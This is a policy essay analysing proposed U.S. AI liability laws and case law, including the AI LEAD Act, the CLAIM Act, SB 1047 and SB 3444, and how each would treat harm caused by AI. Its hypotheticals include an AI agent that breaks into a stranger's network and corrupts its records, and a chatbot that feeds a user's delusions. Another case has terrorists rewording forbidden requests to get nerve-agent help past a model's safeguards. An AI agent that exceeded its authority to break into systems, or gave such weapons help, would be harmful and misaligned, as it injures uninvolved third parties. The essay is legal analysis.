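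For developers, this bill imposes a duty of care limited to one kind of harm. Frontier developers routinely test their models for hacking ability, so they could rarely deny knowing about it. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the parties would make the same arguments about custom, cost and probability as under SB 1047.

Hawley has described the bill differently. Roll Call reported that he wanted companies to be liable for "reckless design". Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, while a company that "should have known" about a risk may have failed to notice it. The difference matters because Murphy wants executives to face prison, and criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness alone. The bill could require recklessness for a conviction but let victims recover damages when a company fails to take reasonable care.

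The CFAA currently bars civil suits under it for the negligent design of software. Unless the bill repeals that bar or makes an exception, developers will argue that it still protects them. The CFAA also gives victims only two years to sue, counted from the act or the discovery of the damage, so a firm that needs longer to learn whose agent attacked it could lose its claim.

Hawley announced the bill on September 29. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it.

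### Trahan's CLAIM Act

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). As Stanciuc describes it, a developer would be responsible for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so the draft contains no duty of care in the usual sense.

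The closest familiar rule is that an employer pays for injuries its employees cause at work, however carefully it hired and trained them. The business that runs an agent looks more like the employer than the developer does, because it gives the agent tasks and earns money from its work. The developer is responsible because it trained the agent and is the only company that can correct the agent's behaviour for every customer. If a customer orders an agent to delete a rival's files, the customer should bear most of the loss, and the final bill should make that clear.

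Strict liability suits these accidents better than it suits catastrophes. A large developer can pay a $3 million claim, so the prospect of paying affects its decisions. If such accidents become common, insurers will also have past claims to base their prices on. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. Under negligence, those third parties would bear the remaining losses, although they never chose to use the agent and gained nothing from it.

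The draft may return in the new Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats plan to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, but does not name a bill.

### The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill

The Future of Life Institute wrote a second model bill for state legislatures to accompany its strict-liability bill for catastrophes. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* sets out this second bill, which covers models that could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure if they operated without human control. The bill sets no minimum amount of harm for a lawsuit, so the parents of one harmed child could sue.

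The bill declares a frontier model to be a product and its developer to be the manufacturer. This would settle a question that courts have only begun to answer. In *Garcia*, the judge accepted that a chatbot app could be a product and let a product-liability claim go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

A claimant must still prove a defect under the state's existing law. To decide whether there was one, the court would consider three things:

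1. whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing in time;
2. whether the companies involved had reasonable safety and security protocols;
3. whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence.

The last two are questions about care, even though the bill speaks of defects, so a plaintiff's lawyer would present much the same evidence as in a negligence case. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence. The developer would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years after release, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. This is the bill's most useful provision, because developers would no longer benefit from not keeping records.

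The bill also extends liability to distributors and deployers. Suppose a jury blames the developer for 70% of a $3 million loss, a reseller for 10% and the business using the model for 20%. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full $3 million from any of them. If the developer were bankrupt, the two smaller companies would have to cover its $2.1 million share.

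Neither Tsalidis's bill nor the AI LEAD Act makes clear whether that result is intended. Tsalidis's bill makes each company jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause, which could mean that each pays only its own share. The AI LEAD Act makes developers and deployers jointly liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which is close to a contradiction.

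Frontier developers could not use contracts to pass their liability to customers. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else caused the harm by substantially altering the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would a change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that publishes a model's weights would therefore often remain the manufacturer of a version with the safeguards removed.

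In its summary of the companion bill on catastrophes, the Future of Life Institute (2026) concedes that proving a defect is a "significant hurdle" for plaintiffs.

| Text | Who could be liable | Basis of liability | Remedies | Time to sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley framework (2023) | AI companies | Privacy, civil-rights and other recognized harms; no standard of care | Unspecified | Unspecified | Outline only |
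| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers; deployers in some cases | Reasonable care in design and warnings; express warranty; strict liability for defects | Damages, injunctions, legal fees; civil penalties in federal government cases | Four years from discovery of harm and cause | Pending |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Operators and developers of agents | Developers: no reasonable safeguards against hacking. Operators: knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause damage | Civil liability and criminal penalties | Two years under the existing CFAA | Pending |
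| CLAIM Act (2026) | Developers | Harm by agents, despite reasonable care | Damages | Not reported | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute bill (2026) | Frontier developers, distributors, deployers | Defect under state law, judged partly by reasonable protocols and testing | Those of state product-liability law | Set by state law | Model bill |

### A claim by a firm that never dealt with the developer

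Suppose a market-research company uses an AI agent to collect prices from public websites. The agent runs on a large developer's frontier model. When a parts wholesaler's website blocks it, the agent exploits a security flaw, enters the wholesaler's network and corrupts its stock records. The wholesaler is a corporation with no connection to either company. It spends $400,000 restoring the records and loses $2.6 million in sales.

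The wholesaler first has to find out whose agent it was. The wholesaler's logs show only an address at a cloud provider, so it may need one court order to make the provider name the customer and another to make the customer name the model. The AI LEAD Act allows time for this, because its four-year limit does not start until the wholesaler knows, or should know, what caused the damage.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the wholesaler may not be able to sue. The section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill treats an individual and a corporation as different kinds of "person", and in 2012 the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean only a human being. A state attorney general could seek an injunction, but could seek damages only "on behalf of individuals". The omission of companies looks accidental, because the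 bill's findings mention harm to businesses and its definition of a claimant includes companies. Replacing "an individual" with "any person" would correct it.

If Congress made that change, the court would probably dismiss the market-research company from the case, because it neither modified the agent nor misused it on purpose. To win against the developer on the design claim, the wholesaler would have to prove that:

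1. the developer failed to take reasonable care over the agent's design;
2. when the developer released the agent, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of break-ins, and the agent was not reasonably safe without it;
3. the failure was a proximate cause of the damage;
4. the wholesaler suffered a harm that the bill recognizes.

The wholesaler can easily show that its injury qualifies, because the bill covers financial injury. To show that a reasonable alternative existed, it might call an expert to testify that a competitor's agent stops and asks its user when a website refuses access. The developer would probably reply that break-ins are rare and that constant questions would make the agent useless. The wholesaler must also show that the alternative would probably have stopped this break-in.

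The bill offers injured people some help if the developer's records are unclear. A jury may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, provided that the defect was at least part of the cause. An agent hacking a stranger while collecting prices seems to qualify, though courts have little experience of what "ordinarily" happens with agents. The wholesaler could also bring the strict-liability claim and hope that the judge reads "defective condition" broadly. The bill expressly removes the defence that the wholesaler never bought anything from the developer.

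A corporation can sue under the Future of Life Institute's bill wherever state product-liability law allows it. The wholesaler would have to prove that the model met the bill's definition, that it was defective, that the defect caused the damage, and that the case had a connection to the state. It could sue the developer and the market-research company together. Its best evidence might be that the agent broke in within seconds, so nobody at the market-research company could have stopped it. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

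Damages are the weak point because the model bill does not define harm, and state product-liability law usually does not compensate a business for purely financial losses. Courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. If it doesn't count, the wholesaler could prove everything else and still recover nothing. Adding the AI LEAD Act's definition of harm would solve this.

The Hawley and Murphy bill would suit the wholesaler better, because the CFAA already lets companies sue and covers both the cost of restoring data and revenue lost to an interruption. But the wholesaler would still have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable, which the CLAIM Act would not require.

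The Hugging Face attack would be harder to bring under the AI LEAD Act. OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold or distributed them, and the bill judges most defects at the time of sale or distribution. The bill's definition of a developer includes companies that build AI for their own use, which suggests that the sponsors wanted to cover them, but its tests for liability do not fit them. Adding "or first use, including internal testing" to those tests would close the gap. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the gaps in liability for agents are especially serious where model developers are concerned.

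## How the statutory duty fits with existing tort law

The wholesaler whose records an AI agent corrupted could also sue for ordinary negligence, which needs no new statute. The wording of a new act would determine whether that claim survives. Some AI bills would keep every existing claim, while others would abolish some of them.

### The general duty of care

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because state courts have not settled whether software is a product. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the general duty of care already exposes frontier developers to lawsuits.

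California's *Civil Code section 1714* makes people liable for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care". It singles out one industry, stating that the design, distribution and marketing of firearms are "not exempt" from this duty. The legislature added that sentence in 2002, a year after the state's highest court threw out a negligence suit against the maker of guns used in a mass shooting. A similar sentence about AI models would remove most doubt about whether their developers owe a duty of care, without creating a new regulatory system.

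Courts can make exceptions to section 1714. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed seven factors for them to consider. Three concern foreseeability: whether the harm was foreseeable, how certain the injury is, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it. The other four are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. Judges apply these factors to a category of conduct, such as "releasing a model without testing it", rather than to one company's behaviour.

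Negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". Suppose a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that causes a child severe distress by talking to her in a sexualized way. Under current law, the developer may not owe the customer or the child a duty of care. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person performed them. A legislature could create this duty faster and specify in advance which torts and crimes it covers.

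Section 1714.46 of California's civil code, which Ramakrishnan cites, already bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. A developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

### Crimes committed with a model

Tort law treats people who create a danger differently from people who fail to protect others from it. The latter usually owe no duty unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

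Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he plans to kill his mother, and then does. If the chatbot had spent weeks agreeing with his delusion that she was poisoning him, her family could argue that the developer helped create the danger. If it had only received the message and changed the subject, they would have to show that the developer had a special relationship with him, which is far from clear when it has millions of users and knows them only by an email address.

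When a criminal uses a model as a tool, the developer has contributed to the danger by supplying it. But judges have been reluctant to let juries decide whether a seller was careless to make an ordinary sale when some customers might misuse the product. They have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for making the theft possible. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that a developer should never be liable for misuse.

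RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide for non-lawyers, warns that how courts will treat third-party misuse is uncertain and may differ markedly between states. This is one of the questions in the field that a statute could do the most to settle.

Even if the developer owed a duty, it would argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation, but under the usual rule, a crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock cannot escape liability for a burglary because the burglar chose to break in. Similarly, a developer whose fault was failing to guard against weapons misuse would struggle to argue that a weapons attack was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if its model had explained basic chemistry to someone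 who did the rest alone.

### The Gilead decision

In August 2026 the California Supreme Court decided a drug case that may limit negligence claims against AI developers. Gilead Sciences made two related HIV drugs, TDF and TAF, and began selling TDF in 2001. It compared the two in a two-week trial with 30 patients, then stopped developing TAF in 2004. It resumed work in 2010 and won approval for TAF in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

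Patients who suffered kidney, bone or tooth damage after taking TDF sued Gilead, alleging that it knew TAF was safer and held it back to protect sales of the older drug. Gilead denied knowing this. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective but argued that section 1714 still required the company to take reasonable care in deciding when to release TAF.

The California Supreme Court ruled for Gilead in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). Justice Groban wrote that a manufacturer owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one. The decision ended nearly 23,000 cases, according to Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court Victory* (2026).

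Most of the majority's reasoning applied the *Rowland* factors. The majority reasoned that a company cannot know after a small early trial that a new drug is safer, so it cannot foresee that a delay will hurt anyone. TAF might have failed in larger trials, regulators might have rejected it, or doctors might have kept prescribing TDF. The majority also feared that the duty would discourage research, because a company that never studied an alternative could not later face a claim that it had developed one too slowly.

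The majority had "substantial doubt" that a manufacturer can ever be liable in negligence for injuries from a product without a defect, but left the question open. Chief Justice Guerrero would have ruled out such claims. Justice Kruger, joined by two others in the majority, wrote that precedent limits these claims to defective products, but allowed that a theory not yet identified might be an exception. Justice Evans dissented, calling the result "sweeping immunity" for drug companies.

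### What Gilead may mean for AI models

The closest AI equivalent is a developer that keeps selling one model while a safer successor is unfinished. Gilead's argument would be weaker here because an AI company can often test a new model in weeks, and no agency has to approve it. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the court's reasoning depends heavily on the alternative drug not having finished large-scale testing. But the majority worried about other industries, giving the example of a carmaker sued for not installing automatic braking sooner.

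Developers will probably rely more on the court's doubts about negligence without a defect. They can argue that if a model is a product, an injured person must prove that it was defective, not just that the company was careless.

This would change little for most claims, because a plaintiff can describe a missing safeguard as a design defect. California's risk-benefit test for design defects weighs the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design, which are much the same factors as in the Hand test. The patients in Gilead lost partly because they had conceded that the product was sound, and few people suing an AI company would concede that.

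The doubts matter more when the developer was careless about something other than the model's design. Suppose a developer makes an unfiltered model for security professionals and sells access to a criminal after barely checking who he is. The model works as intended. Ramakrishnan lists "careless entrustments" of dangerous but nondefective models among the harms that negligence covers but product liability handles poorly. After Gilead, a California court might decide that negligence doesn't cover them either. Plaintiffs have a safer negligence claim when weights are stolen or an accident happens during internal use, because the company hasn't put a product on the market.

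Classifying models as products could therefore hurt the people it is supposed to help. The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill and the AI LEAD Act both do this. Any bill that does should state that ordinary negligence claims remain available whether or not the model was defective.

Gilead also makes a statutory duty more valuable in California than it would seem from section 1714 alone. The majority accepted that statutes and regulations can define what reasonable care requires in a particular setting. If the legislature required developers to vet the customers of their most dangerous models, a court would have much less reason to ask whether the model had a defect.

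### Four ways to treat existing claims

A new act can leave existing tort claims unchanged, give courts a standard for deciding them, protect developers who comply with it, or replace the claims altogether.

| Effect on existing claims | Example | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them intact | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Its duties were "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" |
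| Supplies the standard of care | California Evidence Code, section 669 | No special clause needed in the AI statute |
| Helps a developer that complied | Colorado's 2024 AI law (repealed) | A "rebuttable presumption that a developer used reasonable care" |
| Replaces them | RISE Act (pending) | Applies to "any claim arising under State law" that falls within its immunity |

The simplest choice is to leave existing tort claims intact. A clause like SB 1047's prevents a company from arguing that the legislature meant to replace those claims. It also addresses the concern that a judge might treat a compute threshold as a sign that smaller developers owe no duty.

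**Negligence per se** lets a victim use the violation of a safety statute to prove carelessness. In California, a court presumes that the defendant was negligent if the defendant violated a statute or regulation, the violation caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

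SB 53 shows how this might work for AI. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. Suppose a developer's framework promises tests for chemical-weapons risk, the developer skips them, and a novice uses the model to make a gas that kills 12 people. The families could cite the violation instead of arguing about how much testing was reasonable. The developer would reply that SB 53 is about catastrophes with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, so 12 deaths are not the kind of event it was meant to prevent. The families have the better argument, since the type of attack is the same and the number of victims depended partly on luck. But a court might disagree. The legislature could avoid the dispute by specifying that smaller harms of the same kind count.

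The rule is much more useful when a statute sets specific requirements than when it requires only "reasonable care". To show a violation of a reasonable-care requirement, the victim would have to prove that the developer was careless, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

**A compliance defence** helps the developer rather than the plaintiff. Ordinarily, complying with a safety statute is evidence of care but is not conclusive, because the statute may require too little. Colorado's presumption of reasonable care went somewhat further, but it applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, who could still try to rebut it.

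The main argument for going further and granting immunity is that it would encourage openness. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity as the "carrot" that a legislature could offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. A developer that need not fear lawsuits has less reason to hide a bad test result. This is a real advantage, but it depends on the quality of the audits. If a company can earn immunity just by describing its precautions, it has no financial reason to make them good. It would be better to protect only those developers that an independent body has found to meet a standard higher than ordinary care.

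**Replacing claims** makes most sense when victims are compensated another way. Workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault, and in return they mostly lose the right to sue their employer. A federal programme has done something similar for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, and Ramakrishnan cites research crediting the manufacturers' protection from lawsuits with reviving the vaccine market. The ARI report calls a similar fund for AI agents a "net". It would pay victims quickly, but careful companies would subsidize careless ones unless each developer's contribution depended on its safety record. None of the main AI bills that would remove claims sets up such a fund.

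### Preemption and savings clauses

Congress can expressly preempt state law in the text of a statute. Courts also find implied preemption when a state rule would obstruct a federal one. Tort law is state law, so either kind of preemption can bar a negligence claim.

Whether federal law blocks state tort suits has depended on small differences in statutory wording. Federal law bars states from imposing "requirements" on certain medical devices that differ from federal ones, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that "requirements" include the duties enforced through tort suits. A patient injured by an approved balloon catheter therefore could not sue. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court read a ban on state boat-safety laws or regulations to cover only statutes and regulations, so a man whose wife had died after falling from a boat could sue the maker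 of its motor.

The best-known attempt at AI preemption used the second kind of wording. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing "any law or regulation" that regulates AI models or systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If the ban had become law, victims would have relied on *Sprietsma* to argue that negligence claims survived.

Later drafts would have displaced different things:

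- **The Great American AI Act** would preempt state laws for three years. Because it would also copy the main state frontier statutes into federal law, developers would keep broadly similar obligations. Its effect on tort claims would depend on whether a court read the clause to include judge-made law, so the final bill should say.
- **The Senate talks of September 2026** contemplated ending state enforcement on some of the risks that the federal duty would cover. If that included tort claims and only the commerce secretary could enforce the new duty, victims of a catastrophe would have nobody to sue.
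- **The White House framework of March 2026** is the most direct threat to negligence claims. It would stop states penalizing developers for other people's unlawful conduct. Damages compensate and do not punish, so a victim could argue that they are not penalties. But the Supreme Court has long recognized that an award of damages can regulate conduct as effectively as a fine.

In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. One exception allows a suit if the company knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation led to the harm. If Congress copied that arrangement for AI, a statutory duty of care could become victims' only basis for suing.

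A savings clause preserves specified state laws or claims, but may preserve less than it appears to. The federal car-safety statute once provided that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Court accepted that the savings clause protected tort suits from the statute's express preemption clause. It still rejected her claim, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have removed that choice.

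An AI developer could make the same argument if a federal agency let companies choose between, say, monitoring users and restricting access. To block that argument, a savings clause should preserve common-law claims by name and state that federal standards are a minimum. Congress could still displace the state frontier statutes, which prompt most complaints about conflicting rules.

### The RISE Act

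Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers whose AI products are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for the product's errors if, before deployment, it published:

- a model card, which describes the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations;
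- a model specification, covering the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- clear documentation for professionals about known limitations and failures.

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI product that misses a tumour. If the developer had disclosed that the product performed badly on that kind of scan, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice but not the developer. The developer would lose this immunity if it had been reckless. It would also lose immunity if it had taken more than 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new failure, and the delay had caused the injury. The patient could still sue the developer for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

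This division is sensible when the professional can understand the warning and check the result. It works less well as products become better than the people supervising them, because a doctor who overrules a machine that usually performs better may do more harm than good. The bill also requires only disclosure, so a developer that knew of an inexpensive fix could publish the flaw, leave it in place and stay immune, provided its conduct was no worse than careless.

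The immunity also seems to block claims by people who never hired a professional. If an engineer relies on an AI product's faulty calculation and a bridge collapses, the text protects the developer from civil liability for the error, not only from claims by the engineer's client. Pedestrians injured on the bridge would have to sue the engineer, whose insurance might cover only a small part of their losses. Limiting the immunity to clients' claims would fix this.

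The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its intended start date, December 1, 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois bill SB 3444 offered much broader protection. A developer could not be held liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its risk assessments when the model came out.

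The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and the bill set no minimum quality for any of them. A developer could skip both documents if it expected no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or by signing an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models. The agency's tests did not have to show that the model was safe.

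The timing requirement also left a gap. The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release", so a developer that promised to monitor users and stopped a month after release could argue that it was still protected. For an AI service, developers take many of the most useful precautions after release.

Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was unlikely to pass, and its standard was described as a "very low" bar. The Senate had by then extended the committee deadline from March 27 to April 24, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The bill stalled in May, after OpenAI disowned the shield. Even if it had passed, it would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Negligence claims would then presumably have revived, unless the federal law had abolished them too.

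### Section 230 and the output of models

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so people generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. It also overrides inconsistent state law. Where it applies, it would defeat claims under a state's statutory duty of care as well as negligence claims.

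Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that Section 230 protects website owners from liability for other people's content but does not protect software in general. The dispute is whether a model's output counts as other people's content. A developer can argue that the model only recombines text that humans wrote, in response to a request a user typed. But the law denies protection to anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. A model usually writes sentences that nobody has written before, and its developer trained it to write them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the law's two main authors, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

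Whether the developer is protected may depend on what the model did. If a chatbot quotes a defamatory web page and links to it, it resembles a search engine, and the developer has a fair claim to protection. The claim is weak if the chatbot composes instructions for a nerve agent. The developer has hardly any claim if an AI agent breaks into a company's network, because the company's complaint is about the break-in, not about published material.

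Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that an app feature displaying a user's speed encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned the company's own product and did not depend on anything a user posted. A claim that a developer failed to monitor for weapons misuse could be framed the same way. Congress could end most of the uncertainty by adding a sentence that excludes generated output, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023.

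### One claim under three sets of rules

Suppose terrorists with little training use a model hosted on its developer's servers to make a nerve agent, and kill 300 people. The developer's tests before release had found that rewording a forbidden request worked four times in ten. The developer had considered but rejected a $20 million monitoring system that a competitor used and that would have stopped 80% of such attacks. It did follow its published safety protocol, under which staff read a small sample of users' conversations each week. The daughter of one victim sues the developer.

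**Without an AI statute**, the first dispute is over whether the developer owed the daughter a duty. The developer argues that it did not attack anyone and that its model was not defective. The daughter replies that the company supplied the terrorists' expertise and knew how easily its safeguards failed. She should probably win on the *Rowland* factors because the harm was foreseeable and the precaution was affordable, although the difficulty of insuring against mass casualties counts against her.

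The jury then decides whether skipping the system was careless. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the total loss is $3 billion, and the system was worth buying if it reduced the chance of such an attack by more than 1 in 150. The plaintiff can prove causation because the system had an 80% chance of preventing the attack, and she only has to show that it more likely than not would have done so.

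She may still recover less than she expects. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for non-financial losses such as loss of companionship. If the jury puts 80% of the blame on the terrorists and 20% on the developer, and values her loss of companionship at $5 million, the developer pays $1 million. The developer could still have to pay for all of her financial loss.

Under SB 1047, the developer would find it much harder to dispute that it owed a duty. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. It gave victims no new right to sue, but it preserved the daughter's existing claim, and a court could look to the statute for the standard of care.

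Negligence per se would not help her much, because the developer followed its protocol and she would have to show that it broke the general duty, using the same evidence as before. The bill's four factors would help her more, because one of them is how a developer's precautions compare with those of its competitors. She would also have better documents, since the bill required the developer to record its tests and undergo an annual audit. Causation and the division of damages would not change.

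**With SB 3444**, had the attack happened in Illinois, the developer would probably ask the court to dismiss the case because the deaths meet the bill's definition of critical harm and the developer published and followed its protocol. The bill required the protocol to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm but set no minimum standard, so the weekly sample would probably be enough. If the protocol covered the bill's other topics and the developer published the required report, the daughter would have to prove recklessness, because proof of carelessness would no longer be enough. Her best evidence is that the company knew its safeguards failed four times in ten and released the model anyway. The company would answer that it had trained the model to refuse and honestly thought this was enough.

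The shield would also weaken the developer's incentive to buy monitoring. If victims could prove recklessness in only one case in ten, the developer's expected payout for the attack would fall from $3 billion to $300 million. The $20 million monitoring system would then be worth buying only if it reduced the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 15. The developer would have a reason to promise as little monitoring as possible in its protocol, since it would lose the protection if it promised the system and then failed to install it before release.

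The shield depends on the number of victims in a way that is hard to defend. If the attack had killed 99 people, seriously injured nobody else and done little damage to property, it would not have been a critical harm, so the shield would not have applied and the daughter could have sued for ordinary negligence.

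## Industry objections and the veto of SB 1047

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No other American bill with a duty of care against AI catastrophes has come as close to becoming law, and companies will probably raise the same objections to the next one.

### Supporters and opponents

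The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill and responded to its veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in machine learning, supported the bill. Elon Musk also supported it, although it would probably have covered his company xAI.

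Most of the industry opposed SB 1047, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked Newsom to veto it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that publish open software and models, supported the bill's aims but wanted changes to protect open-source developers.

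Opposition from Democrats in Congress may have mattered more to a Democratic governor. Eight California members wrote to Newsom on August 15 with "serious concerns", and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, publicly opposed the bill. Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again four days later that the amended version was better but that the legislature should still reject it.

Many of the best-known criticisms predate those amendments. Meta wrote in June, and Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla in early August. Some of their complaints were fair at the time but do not apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

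### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic tried to amend the bill instead of defeating it. In its July letter, it promised support only if legislators made all its proposed changes. The table compares its main requests with the final text from the California Legislature.

| Request in July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of a company's safety protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
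| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though an existing agency and a new board took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules requiring uniform prices for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Partly adopted: most fines on developers required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
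| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Rejected: the bill listed the required contents |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Rejected: the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Rejected |
| Remove the catch-all from the definition of critical harm | Rejected |

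Anthropic got most of what it wanted on the central question of how the state would judge a developer's care. Its failed requests mostly concerned administration, and in August it wrote to Newsom that the administrative burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state used its powers judiciously. The letter set out the bill's pros and cons but did not ask him to sign the bill. In it, Anthropic also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had realized too late how much resistance unnecessary burdens would cause.

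### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. His objections were narrower than the industry's and did not include liability for misuse, vague wording, open-source models or competition with China. The bill's final text addresses some of his objections better than others.

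Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the $100 million cost floor left out cheap but dangerous models, but that is a reason to extend the duty to some smaller models. The veto left the large models without a statutory duty too. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047.

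Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This is partly true. The developer of a covered model would have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit even if its only customers were shops using the model to answer questions about opening hours. But the bill would have placed no duties on the shops, and the developer would have written one protocol for the model, however many customers it had. Newsom's criteria are also better at identifying the risk of discrimination than of terrorism, because someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a nerve agent is not using it in a recognizably high-risk setting.

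Newsom objected that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The bill took its initial threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and nobody had shown that danger began at that point. From 2027, however, a state agency would have had to update the thresholds every year, considering how much computing power had been used to train models identified as dangerous. Developers would also have had to test their models and keep the results, which would have provided the evidence Newsom said was missing.

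The law had to be adaptable, and the final text was more so than the veto message implied. It provided for annual updates to the thresholds and to the state's guidance and auditing rules, and required developers to review their protocols every year. The standard of reasonable care also changes as knowledge improves. The definition of critical harm was fixed, apart from an inflation adjustment, but the kinds of disaster a legislature wants to prevent are unlikely to change much from year to year.

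The first of the four objections is the strongest. A drafter could answer it by letting an agency designate smaller models as covered, and could partly answer the second by reducing paperwork for models whose tests show no dangerous capability.

### Liability for other people's misuse

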